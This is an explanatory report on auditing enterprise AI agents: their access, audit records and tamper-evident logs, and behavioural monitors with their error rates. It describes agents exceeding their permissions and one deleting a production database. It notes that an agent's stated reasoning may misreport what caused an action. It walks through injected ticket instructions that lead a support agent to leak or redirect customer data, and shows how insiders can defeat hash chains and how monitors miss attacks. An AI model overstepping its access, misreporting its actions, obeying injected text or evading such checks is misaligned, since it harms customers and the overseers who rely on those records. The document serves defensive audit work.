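Companies appear to overestimate how well they limit their agents' access. In a survey described in SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said their agents received access scoped to the task. Third-party add-ons can also introduce excess access. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", packages that extend what an agent can do, and confirmed unnecessary privileges in 6,590 of them. The paper calls the problem widespread, though it was confirmed in just under 10% of the skills examined.

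### Where the data can go

Permissions that look harmless individually can together let an agent leak data. Auditors therefore check whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The Frontier Model Forum warns about this combination, which practitioners call the lethal trifecta.

For the support agent, the auditor marks the ticket reader as a source of untrusted content, the customer lookup as access to private data, and the email tool as a way to send data out. Other ways for data to leave are easier to overlook. A web search sends its query to another company, a note on a ticket may be visible to the customer, and in EchoLeak data could leave through an automatic request from the employee's own software.

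The auditor has to consider the whole session, because the model still has the text of a customer record after the credential used to fetch it expires. Parkinson and colleagues therefore count every kind of access an agent has had since its session began. They follow the Agents Rule of Two, a guideline that allows an agent any two of the three kinds of access within a session. The third kind includes changing things in other systems as well as sending data out, so the refund tool counts.

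Splitting the work between agents doesn't necessarily help. One agent might read tickets and save summaries to a shared folder, while another reads the folder, looks up customers and sends email. Neither appears to combine all three elements, but an instruction in a ticket can reach the second agent through the summary. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining at the design stage how several agents' permissions combine across a company.

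The support agent needs all three, so the auditor checks how far the retailer has narrowed each one. Even if the agent can email only the address on the customer's file, an attacker who is also a customer could have other people's details sent to their own address. The narrower lookup prevents this because the agent can then fetch only the attacker's own record. The unused permission to edit contact details is a good one to remove first, because an injected instruction could make the agent change a customer's address and then send the data to the new one.

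The test covers leaks and manipulation by outsiders. It would have been of little use against the deletion of Lemkin's database, which involved no outsider.

### Testing revocation and writing up the findings

If the agent misbehaves, the retailer needs to stop it and withdraw its access, which OpenAI treats as separate operations. Ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and cancelling a credential may not stop work already under way. Baron found that 42% of respondents would shut down the computing environment the agent runs in. That stops the agent, but anyone who has copied its token can still use it.

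The auditor can test this with a timed drill. In a test environment, the agent starts a batch of refunds and hands some to its sub-agent. A staff member then revokes the agent's access, and the auditor records when each service starts refusing calls, whether queued refunds still go through and whether the sub-agent carries on. If the payment service accepts a token for an hour without checking whether the retailer has cancelled it, an agent that handles 2,000 tickets a day could process about 83 more in that hour, with up to $16,600 in refunds. A shorter token lifetime reduces the loss but makes the agent depend more on the system that issues tokens.

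A drill in revoking an agent's access is better evidence than a manager's assurance. In Baron's survey, 29% of respondents were very confident that they could rapidly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and 35% were moderately confident. A third of all respondents didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed.

A useful audit finding includes the rule, the evidence, the possible harm, the repair and the person responsible. For example, an auditor might report that the agent retrieved an unrelated customer's record while working on a test ticket, that the same credential gives access to 2 million records, and that the head of customer service will replace the lookup by a given date. This gives the owner more to act on than "The agent has excessive access". The auditor repeats the test after the repair.

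OpenAI suggests ranking the findings by what an agent can complete before anyone else has to make a decision. By that standard, an unlimited customer lookup ranks above an excessive right to draft emails that a clerk must approve. The report should also state which changes require a new review, because a supplier's next update could give a read-only connector write access, expanding the agent's reach without any change by the retailer.

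### How often do agents exceed their permissions?

The most prominent figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which surveyed 445 IT and security professionals online in September and November 2025. Only 8% said that agents never exceed their intended permissions, and 53% said that they do so occasionally or sometimes. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped develop the questionnaire. According to Zenity's paraphrase, the question was how often agents were "taking actions beyond what they were designed or authorized to do".

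That wording covers more than broken access controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one to request a quote. The agent's credential evidently let it send the email. So the survey largely measures the gap between what companies meant to allow and what they did allow, which is what an access audit looks for.

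Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, overstates the result when he calls violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations" in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). He appears to count everyone who didn't answer "never", including the 39% who chose neither "never" nor "occasionally or sometimes". But some who answered "never" may have missed violations, since only 16% of respondents had high confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to agents.

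Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports similar results from a later survey of 202 technology and security leaders, conducted for another security vendor, Cequence. The agents' actions had a measurable impact at 29% of the enterprises. The two surveys asked different questions, so the higher figure doesn't establish an increase.

Neither figure gives a rate per task. A company whose agent acted outside its task once in a million runs can count the same as one whose agent does so every week. The retailer can estimate an upper limit on its own rate from its traces. If an auditor checks 500 randomly chosen runs and finds no action outside the task, the true rate is probably below 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At 2,000 tickets a day, that could still mean up to 12 violations daily.

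## What must be recorded to reconstruct an agent's actions?

Auditors who sample past runs and investigators who reconstruct one that went wrong depend on what the company recorded at the time. Ordinary software logs rarely contain enough to establish what an agent did and on whose authority.

### Why a log is not an audit record

Suppose the support agent refunds $180 for a coffee machine that arrived broken. The refund tool might log "14:32:07 refund ok, order 48213, 180.00". A programmer can use that entry to check that the tool works, but it doesn't record which agent issued the refund, what the customer asked for, which rule allowed the refund or who, if anyone, approved it.

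Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, distinguishes log entries from audit records by their purpose. Programmers write log entries for debugging, in whatever form and wherever in the code they like. An audit record is for someone who may have to judge the action long afterwards, with access to only part of the system. Tallam therefore wants every audit record to have the same fields, every decision to produce a record, any later alteration to be detectable, and each record to make sense when others are missing.

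The five planes in the title are one component that decides whether an action may proceed and four sets of controls (network, identity, endpoint and data) that carry out the decision. Companies usually keep a separate log for each. Tallam's design combines these logs, so one record contains the decision and whether each control enforced it. For example, if a rule requires the database to mask card numbers before the agent reads an order, an auditor can check that the masking happened. Tallam has tested the core of the design in simulation but not with a working agent.

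For the $180 refund, a full record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ticket 7731, full text | Whether the ticket contained an injected instruction |
| Authority | Customer C-2210, own orders only; token for ticket 7731, held by the support agent | On whose behalf the agent acted, and within what limits |
| Tool | Refund tool, version 3.2 | Which program made the change |
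| Parameters | Order 48213, $180.00, original card | What exactly the agent asked for |
| Data touched | Customer record C-2210; order 48213 | Whose information the agent read |
| Policy decision | Allow, under refund rule 4, version 7 | Which rule applied at the time |
| Approval | None; rule 4 requires none up to $200 | Whether the agent skipped a person |
| Result | Payment company accepted, reference P-90417, 14:32:07 | Whether the money moved |
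| Model and configuration | Model version; instructions, version 12; tool list, version 5 | Which system was running |

The approval field needs an entry even though nobody had to approve the refund. If it were blank, an investigator couldn't tell whether the rule required no approval, the agent bypassed a required approval, or the software failed to record one.

Audit records can easily omit an action's parameters, the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points to a draft internet standard whose minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not its parameters. A record that met only this minimum could show that the support agent sent an email, but not that the email went to a stranger.

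It also matters when the record is created. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that software should create the record when the event happens, not reconstruct it when the job ends. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a stricter design that must store the record before an action can run. The paper concludes that every executed action will have a record, but this is true only of actions that go through that system. A record written in advance also can't contain the result, so the retailer would need a second entry once the payment company replies.

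### Five properties, and what they cost

Nian and colleagues list five properties a system needs for an audit to reach a defensible verdict. The first, action recoverability, means that the record contains the actions that matter in enough detail to reconstruct them. They measure it by coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity, the average share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. If an agent makes six tool calls to handle a ticket, and the log lists all six but keeps only two of the eight necessary fields for each, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 25%.

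Lifecycle coverage means the record includes retries, approvals and handoffs as well as completed actions. Policy checkability means an auditor can decide from the record whether the agent followed a rule. For example, if the record format has no field for the amount, nobody can check whether the agent kept to a $200 refund limit. Responsibility attribution means the auditor can trace an action from the tool back through any sub-agents to the person who started it.

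The last property, evidence integrity, concerns whether someone could have altered the record unnoticed. Nian and colleagues grade it 0 for no protection, 1 for a log that only accepts additions, 2 for a log with linked entries, and 3 for a log with digital signatures. They argue that all five properties are necessary because each can fail while the other four hold, but they do not formally prove that the five are enough.

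Their evidence comes from three studies, all using the team's own tools. One scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most of these concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Such faults make trustworthy records less likely, but the scan didn't measure how complete the projects' records were.

Another study tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. For a ticket with six tool calls, the delay would total about 50 milliseconds. Even if it were ten times longer in a busy production system, it would be a weak reason not to keep records.

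The remaining study examined what investigators can recover when the logs are gone. The researchers hid statistical patterns in the text that each agent generated, then used them to work out which of four to six agents had written each part. They attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly across the main settings. In a harder test, with all the agents' identifiers removed, the method scored only 21% to 24% on a different measure. The method also can't recover a missing approval or repair an altered entry. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet carried out a complete audit of one deployed system.

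### How a hash chain reveals tampering

A hash function, H, turns a record of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash. Even a small change to the record produces a different hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find another record with the same one. In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, and h(i) is its hash. In a toy version, H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds a number that stands for the new record, and keeps the remainder after division by 101. The chain starts from 0 and covers a customer lookup (12), the refund (180) and an email (35). Someone then changes the refund to 80.

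| Record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup, 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Refund, 180 changed to 80 | 62 | 63 |
| Email, 35 | 65 | 72 |

Anyone who recalculates the chain gets 63 where the log has 62, and the email's hash no longer matches either, even though nobody touched that record. This toy function would be easy to cheat, so real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose output can run to 78 digits. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, also includes a sequence number in each hash so that its check can tell a gap from an altered entry.

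Someone who controls the whole log can still change the refund, recalculate every later hash and leave a log that passes the check. Only someone who already holds the original final hash, 65, can tell that the log has changed. The aiAuthZ design therefore lets the operator copy the latest hash to outside storage that accepts additions but no changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out more generally that outsiders must still trust the operator if the log stays within the operator's own systems. Digital signatures don't solve this if the operator holds the signing key, because it can sign the altered log.

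A deletion at the end of the log is even easier to miss. If someone deletes the email record, the remaining two hashes are still correct, and the log contains no sign of a third. Tallam deleted one record at a random position in each of 2,000 trials. The hash chain alone exposed 88.2% of the deletions, and every one it missed was a deletion of the last record. With outside confirmation of the latest hash, detection rose to 100%.

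We can infer little about real logs from the 88.2% detection rate. Random deletion would produce a miss rate of nearly 12% in logs of eight or nine records, because it would hit the last record about that often. In a log of a million records, random deletion would almost never hit the end, but an insider who wants to hide the latest refund would always delete from there. Even if the retailer sends its latest hash to an outside party once an hour, that insider can still remove the records of anything the agent has done since the last hash was sent.

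A chain cannot reveal an action that the software never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its design goals, and its design protects only the events that reach the recorder. For example, a refund that bypasses the recorder leaves the chain intact.

### Comparing records from different writers

To find missing actions, an auditor needs a record that the agent's own software didn't write, such as the payment company's list of refunds. If that list shows 1,000 refunds made with the agent's credential in March and the retailer's records contain 998, two refunds need explaining. The auditor should also check for refunds that appear only in the retailer's records, because those are faults too. But if the agent gave customers store credit through another tool, the payment company's list wouldn't include it.

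Zhao, whose paper extends the work of Nian and colleagues, applies this approach to companies' claims about their agents. An auditable claim names the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. A claim such as "our agent is safe" can't be audited because it includes none of these. Zhao notes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

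The paper gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March. Each must match an approval that names the recipient and the file, and a separate authorisation server must have issued that approval before the email was sent. For one email, the records from the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway match. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the authorisation server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim, even if every other email complies.

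Somebody did click to approve, but the agent's own software recorded the click, and nothing tied it to that particular recipient and file. A company that wants to rely on approvals should have them recorded by a system that the agent can't write to.

### What a record cannot show

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an audit trail that includes the agent's chain of reasoning, to show why it acted. This reasoning is worth recording because it may reveal, for example, a plan to get around a rule. But, like the Replit agent's account of the deletion, it is generated text and may leave out what actually caused the action. The agent might write that it issued the refund because the pump was broken, when it actually did so because of a hidden line in the ticket.

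An investigator can test this. Suppose the retailer runs the stored ticket 100 times in a test environment, then 100 times without the suspicious line. If the agent issues the refund in 95 runs with the line and 20 without it, the line clearly influences the agent, whatever reason the agent gave. The test requires the full original text and the same model and configuration, which is a strong reason to record all three. If the developer has withdrawn that model version, the investigator can only test a different one. Even a clear result shows how the system tends to behave and can't prove what happened in the original case.

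Similarly, a record can show that a clerk approved a payment two seconds after the request appeared, but, as Zhao acknowledges, it cannot show what the clerk understood or intended. Some rules are also too vague for a program to check from any record. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer. Whether information could identify someone depends on what the recipient already knows.

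### When several companies hold the records

The retailer, the model's developer and the payment company may each hold part of the trace. Tallam's records therefore carry correlation identifiers, which are reference numbers that link each record to the ones before and after it, including those held elsewhere. An investigator can then at least tell which records are missing and whom to ask for them.

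Partial records can also help narrow down what might have happened. Suppose the payment company won't share its log, but the retailer can prove that it gave a sub-agent a token for one order, valid for five minutes and for at most $200 in total. The sub-agent can't have used that token to refund more than $200. By Tallam's definition, such a limit should get tighter as more records arrive. Tallam reports confirming this in 1,000 simulated workflows, but describes the result as a reconstruction that "never shrank" as evidence was added. That is the opposite of getting tighter, so it is unclear what the test confirmed.

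Tallam lists audit records that span organisations as an unsolved problem, partly because each company has its own rules on access and retention. Vendors already sell partial remedies. Help Net Security's *Vorlon adds forensics and response to secure AI agents* describes a product that combines an agent's activity across applications into one record, "available in minutes". The article repeats the vendor's claims and reports no independent test of them.

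Guidance that came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 sets out who is responsible for logging. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies and government institutes, worked on it. Agent developers are responsible for building the logging system, which should capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and for giving users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. Deployers configure the logging for their own use, protect the logs against tampering, and use monitoring and alerts to respond to incidents. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent.

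This division makes sense, but it leaves the retailer dependent on its supplier. The retailer can protect the records it receives, but it can't later add tool call parameters that the agent product doesn't export, so it should check that the product exports them before signing the contract. The guidance on logging also gives no specific duty to tool providers such as the payment company, even though their records are often the best check on the agent's records.

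### Privacy, storage and retention

A record complete enough to reconstruct every ticket also duplicates the retailer's customer data, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR require companies to collect and keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but concede they haven't shown which of these would preserve enough detail for an audit.

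Hash chains make deletion harder, because removing an old record breaks the chain. Tallam gives two options: keep the cryptographic proofs for deleted records, or accept a date before which nobody can verify the log. The aiAuthZ system handles this more neatly by encrypting the sensitive content and calculating the chain from the decision and a hash of that content. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted content but keeps the hash, so an auditor can still verify that the agent made a given decision at a given point in the sequence.

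This method has two weaknesses. The first is that someone who has the hash of an email address can run known addresses through the same function until one matches. Adding a random number to the content before hashing, and erasing that number later, prevents this. The second weakness, which has no technical fix, is that once the retailer erases a ticket's text, investigators cannot rerun the ticket to find out what caused the refund.

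Operators can limit access to records without deleting them. The Agent Flight Recorder design encrypts content by default and lets the operator disclose individual events, so an auditor can examine one refund without seeing thousands of other customers' complaints.

Storing the records of an agent that handles text costs little. If each ticket takes six model calls of 50 kilobytes each, 2,000 tickets a day produce 600 megabytes of records daily, or about 220 gigabytes a year, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Agents that process screenshots or large bodies of code need far more storage. Searching the records can also cost much more than storing them, as OpenAI's review of about 50 petabytes shows.

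The retention period should reflect how long problems take to surface. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion, so a company that erased its traces after 30 days might have had nothing left to search. The retailer could keep full ticket text for perhaps six months, and amounts, decisions, versions and hashes for several years. It could then still check old refunds against the $200 limit after erasing the customers' messages.

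## How does behavioural monitoring work, and how well?

How well behavioural monitoring works depends on where the monitor gets its information, how it judges the agent's actions, and how rare harmful actions are. Buyers can easily overlook the last factor.

### Where the monitor sits

A company can put a monitor on employees' devices, in a gateway that tool calls pass through, or inside the application that runs the agent. It can also analyse the logs that the agent platform keeps.

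| Position | Information available | What it misses | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Programs, files and network connections on that computer | Agents that run on a server; the business purpose of an action | Yes, for actions on the device |
| Tool gateway | Each tool call routed through it, with parameters and result | Calls that take another route; the original request, unless the harness passes it on | Yes |
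| Inside the application | The request, what the model read, each call and result | Other companies' agents; any path a programmer forgot to connect | Yes, if the application obeys the decision |
| Platform's own logs | Whatever the supplier records | Whatever the supplier leaves out | Usually not, because the action is over |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a trade-off in which checks closer to the database or payment system, and further from the model, are harder to bypass but have less information about the task. A monitor in the support agent's harness can compare a $180 refund with the customer's complaint. The payment company can refuse a refund however the request reached it, but it never receives the complaint.

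Monitoring that reads existing logs is the easiest kind to install. *Arcjet launches runtime security to track and control AI agents in production* (Riley, 2026) reports that customers can send agent activity to Arcjet through monitoring tools they already run, without changing any code. Blocking takes more work. *Straiker enables visibility and runtime protection for enterprise AI agents* (Help Net Security) describes a product that raises alerts through a connection to the agent platform but needs a gateway in the path of the traffic to stop anything. A buyer who chooses the quick installation may therefore get only alerts.

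Some companies monitor agents at more than one point. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the software company Gusto sends its coding agents' tool traffic through a gateway that runs its own checks, and then a second model reviews the agents' actions.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule tests an exact condition, such as whether a refund exceeds $200 or an email is going to the customer's address on file. Some rules require the monitor to keep a record of past actions. For example, to limit refunds to three per card per hour, it has to count refunds across runs.

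Rules are fast, give the same result every time and are easy for an auditor to read. In *GuardianAgentBench (2026)*, the rules check each proposed tool call and either pass it, block it or return corrective feedback so that the agent can try again. If the agent runs out of retries, the software blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history.

Rules work only when somebody has anticipated the problem. A $180 refund for a working coffee machine satisfies every rule above. Rules about whole sequences can also raise many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe (2026)* cites a result in which formal rules applied to recorded traces caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. For example, a rule against any refund after a failed lookup would flag every refund to a customer who had first mistyped the order number.

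### Statistical baselines

With a baseline, the monitor estimates how often each action normally occurs and flags the rare ones. The simplest version counts how often each step follows another. Suppose the support agent's past traces give these probabilities for the step after a refund.

| Next step | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Email the customer | 0.7 | 0.5 bits |
| Close the ticket | 0.2 | 2.3 bits |
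| Open another order | 0.099 | 3.3 bits |
| Upload a file to an outside site | 0.001 | 10 bits |

Surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the step's probability, so it rises by one bit each time the probability halves. If the alarm threshold is 8 bits, only the upload triggers it. The monitor can also score a whole run by adding up the surprise of its steps, but long runs then score higher just because they have more steps. It should compare runs of similar length or use the average per step.

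*Your Agent Has a Genome (2026)* applies this kind of counting to 347 traces collected over eight days from an agent in production. It labels every step as explore, execute, plan or verify. These broad labels make patterns easier to find, but a refund and an upload would presumably both count as "execute". The sample is also small for a security baseline, because a legitimate sequence that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 71% chance of being absent from 347 traces.

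*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a more detailed baseline from a gateway's logs. The software learns the order in which an agent usually uses its tools, and a language model then summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs. In the paper's example, a clinic agent uses its tools in the normal order but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. On simulated clinic runs that the researchers generated themselves, the best version caught 96.3% of the abnormal runs, and 96.7% of the runs it flagged were abnormal. In a trial at a technology company, the software caught 132 of 140 altered sequences that staff had planted, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the trial.

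An unusual action may be harmless. If the support agent makes 1,000 refunds a day, an upload will follow a refund about once a day in normal work, perhaps because a courier wants photographs of the broken goods on its claims site. Each of these uploads scores 10 bits and triggers the alarm. A customer who falsely reports a cracked kettle gets the same lookup, $60 refund and email as an honest one, so the email after the refund scores only 0.5 bits. Counting refunds per customer might expose the same person's fifth claim in a month, but not the first.

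If fraud or an attack takes place while the company is collecting its baseline, the monitoring software will treat it as normal behaviour. In TraceAegis, later data can add relationships between tools but never remove them, so somebody should check the traces before the software learns from them.

### Review by a second model

A second language model can read the user's request and the agent's proposed action and judge whether the action fits the request. This can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

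Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, a classifier built on one of Anthropic's Claude models makes most of these decisions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because they might persuade the classifier, and the tool outputs, because they might contain injected instructions. A quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons at length about any action the first stage flags.

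Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Both stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless calls but missed 17% of dangerous ones. With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

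In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Classifiers can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. Such harm accounted for 47 of the 268 dangerous examples that a similar guard missed in *StepGuard (2026)*.

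### Human review of selected cases

A person can get information that no monitor has, for example by phoning the customer. But people who approve nearly every permission request, as Claude Code users do, can easily miss a dangerous one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts of a coding session. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic had an interest in the result, so the gap may well be smaller among staff who look after their own systems. The testers' rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is probably the more useful finding for anyone planning a review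 process. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Reviewers should therefore get a few well-chosen cases. The retailer might send them the largest refunds and the highest-scoring alerts, with the customer's request, the proposed action and the reason for the alert on one screen.

Human review is also needed to measure how often the monitor is wrong, because somebody has to establish the right answer for a set of cases. *Persona Guardrail (2026)* warns that block rates are not error rates, and neither are disagreements between the policy in force and a "shadow" policy, which records its decisions without enforcing them. Reviewers can check a sample of alarms to estimate how many are false, but a sample of unflagged actions rarely includes a missed attack. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 has about a 5% chance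 of containing one. To measure misses, the retailer needs to stage harmful actions in a test environment and count how many the monitor catches.

### Alerting and blocking

An alert adds no delay to the agent's work, but it may come too late, as it would have when Replit's agent deleted the database. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a model that reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious cases to people. In that time, the retailer's support agent would handle about 42 more tickets.

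A monitor that blocks actions can prevent harm, but harmless actions must also wait for its decision. The length of the wait depends on the method. In a load test on a single processor, *Persona Guardrail* completed at least 90% of checks within 100 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took longer than that once the load reached 30 checks per second. The support agent handles 2,000 tickets a day with six tool calls each, so it needs a check every seven seconds on average and would rarely come near that load.

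Large models that reason before answering are much slower. *The Agent Knew (2026)* measured 33 seconds per check for one such monitor, while the agents' own turns took 5.8 to 30 seconds. Six checks would add more than three minutes to each ticket, which is tolerable for an email reply but not for a live chat.

Wrongly blocking work usually does more harm than the delay. If a monitor blocks 1% of harmless calls, a ticket with six calls has a 5.9% chance of at least one interruption, or about 117 tickets a day. In Claude Code, a blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another route, so the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. But when a legitimate refund is blocked, there may be no other route, and the customer has to wait for a clerk.

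Companies can easily misread the number of blocks, because some may be false alarms. About 10% of Gusto's sessions include a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is doing "real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a block if each session had 26 checks, all of harmless actions.

The retailer could sensibly have the monitor automatically block any action that breaks an exact rule, such as the $200 limit, and hold large or irreversible actions for a slower check. Baselines are better used for alerts than for blocking, because so many of the actions they flag are harmless.

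### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful. A detector correctly classifies 98% of the harmful actions and 98% of the harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9.8 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 1,999.8 | 97,990.2 | 99,990 |
| All actions | 2,009.6 | 97,990.4 | 100,000 |

The detector raises about 2,010 alarms a day, of which about 10 are real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would occupy 21 people for eight hours. They would find around 200 false alarms for every real one, which would likely teach them to dismiss alarms without checking.

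In general, the share of alarms that are real is

db / (db + f(1 − b)),

where b is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the share of harmful actions the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it flags. When b is tiny, f matters far more than d. Raising d from 98% to 100% would catch one more harmful action every five days. Cutting f from 2% to 0.01% would leave about 10 false alarms a day, so roughly half of all alarms would be real.

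Straiker, which sells the product mentioned earlier, claims that it detects threats with "over 98% accuracy" and a delay of less than 300 milliseconds. The article in Help Net Security does not describe the test set or give separate rates for missed attacks and false alarms. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct, so in the example above, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate despite missing every attack.

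The 98% would be ambiguous even if the test had equal numbers of attacks and harmless actions. A detector could reach it by catching every attack but flagging 4% of harmless actions, which would mean about 4,000 false alarms a day for this company. It could also reach it by missing 4% of attacks and raising no false alarms. A buyer should ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the same setting, measured on traffic that resembles their own.

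Researchers' figures need the same care, because a smaller share of alarms will be real if abnormal runs are rarer in use than in the test. The results for TraceAegis imply that its clinic test contained about as many normal runs as abnormal ones, and that TraceAegis flagged about 3% of the normal ones. If only 1 run in 10,000 were abnormal, the share of real alarms would fall from 96.7% to about 0.3%. Anthropic's classifier does better because it flags few harmless calls, but at its published rates it would still raise about 408 alarms on the company's 100,000 actions, 8 of them real.

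*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second (2026)* tested a detector that reads a model's internal calculations. It caught 31 of 38 tool calls that leaked data and flagged 5.5% of the calls in runs where the agent refused to leak. But only 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks, and that share would probably be lower in ordinary business, where leaks are presumably far rarer than in this staged test.

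### What outside tests have found

Few independent evaluations of agent monitors seem to exist, and the most detailed ones cover models that anyone can download, sometimes after accepting a licence, rather than commercial services. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) used three test sets to evaluate 15 detectors that screen tool outputs for injected instructions. AgentDojo simulates agents handling office work, travel, banking and Slack messages, and τ-bench simulates customer service agents for a shop and an airline. BIPIA contains emails, tables and answers to coding questions with attacks inserted.

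To get outputs that were certainly harmless, Liu ran each task's correct tool calls without any attack. To compare detection rates, he adjusted each detector to flag 1% of the harmless examples in each set. The AgentDojo set contained 432 attacks, the τ-bench set 584 and the BIPIA set 2,435. The table gives results for seven of the detectors.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at the default setting | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
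|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard scores well on BIPIA but misses nearly every AgentDojo attack at the same false-alarm rate, so its BIPIA score could mislead a buyer. At its default setting, it would also stop 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. The outputs it flagged included the message "Password updated."

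Liu traces the difference to training data. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though not on the attacks in this test. Its training data also included many of the attack texts used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and it caught those no more often than attacks it had not been trained on (52.1% against 55.8%). Horizon-Labs's public training sources contained none of the attacks that Liu searched for, but its developers had trained it on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. So detectors seem to work best on text in the same form as their training examples.

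These detection rates are probably overestimates. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless examples he used for the test, and the attacks came from public collections, so nobody adapted them to a particular detector. For the τ-bench attacks, he put the instructions in product names, and another position might have favoured other detectors.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen et al., 2026) tested eight monitors that review proposed actions. Each scenario keeps the action the same and changes only the authorisation. For example, a refund is permitted while a delegation is active and forbidden after it is revoked. A monitor that always blocks or always allows therefore gets half the cases wrong. Two monitors judged all 160 test cases correctly. Another allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions because it checks for harmful content, and a forbidden refund contains none.

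GPT-OSS Safeguard, one of the two models with perfect scores, did much worse on 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control software. It wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests, or 23%. The other model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrongly denied 10 permitted requests and approved 1 of the 448 forbidden ones. Using both in sequence removed that one wrong approval but blocked another 171 permitted requests, so adding a second reviewer is not always worthwhile.

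The researchers also found that some blocks involved no judgement. When they asked a smaller model for a structured report, 117 to 124 of its 160 answers contained no usable decision, and the system blocked the action each time. Counting only the forbidden actions stopped would make this formatting fault look like good security.

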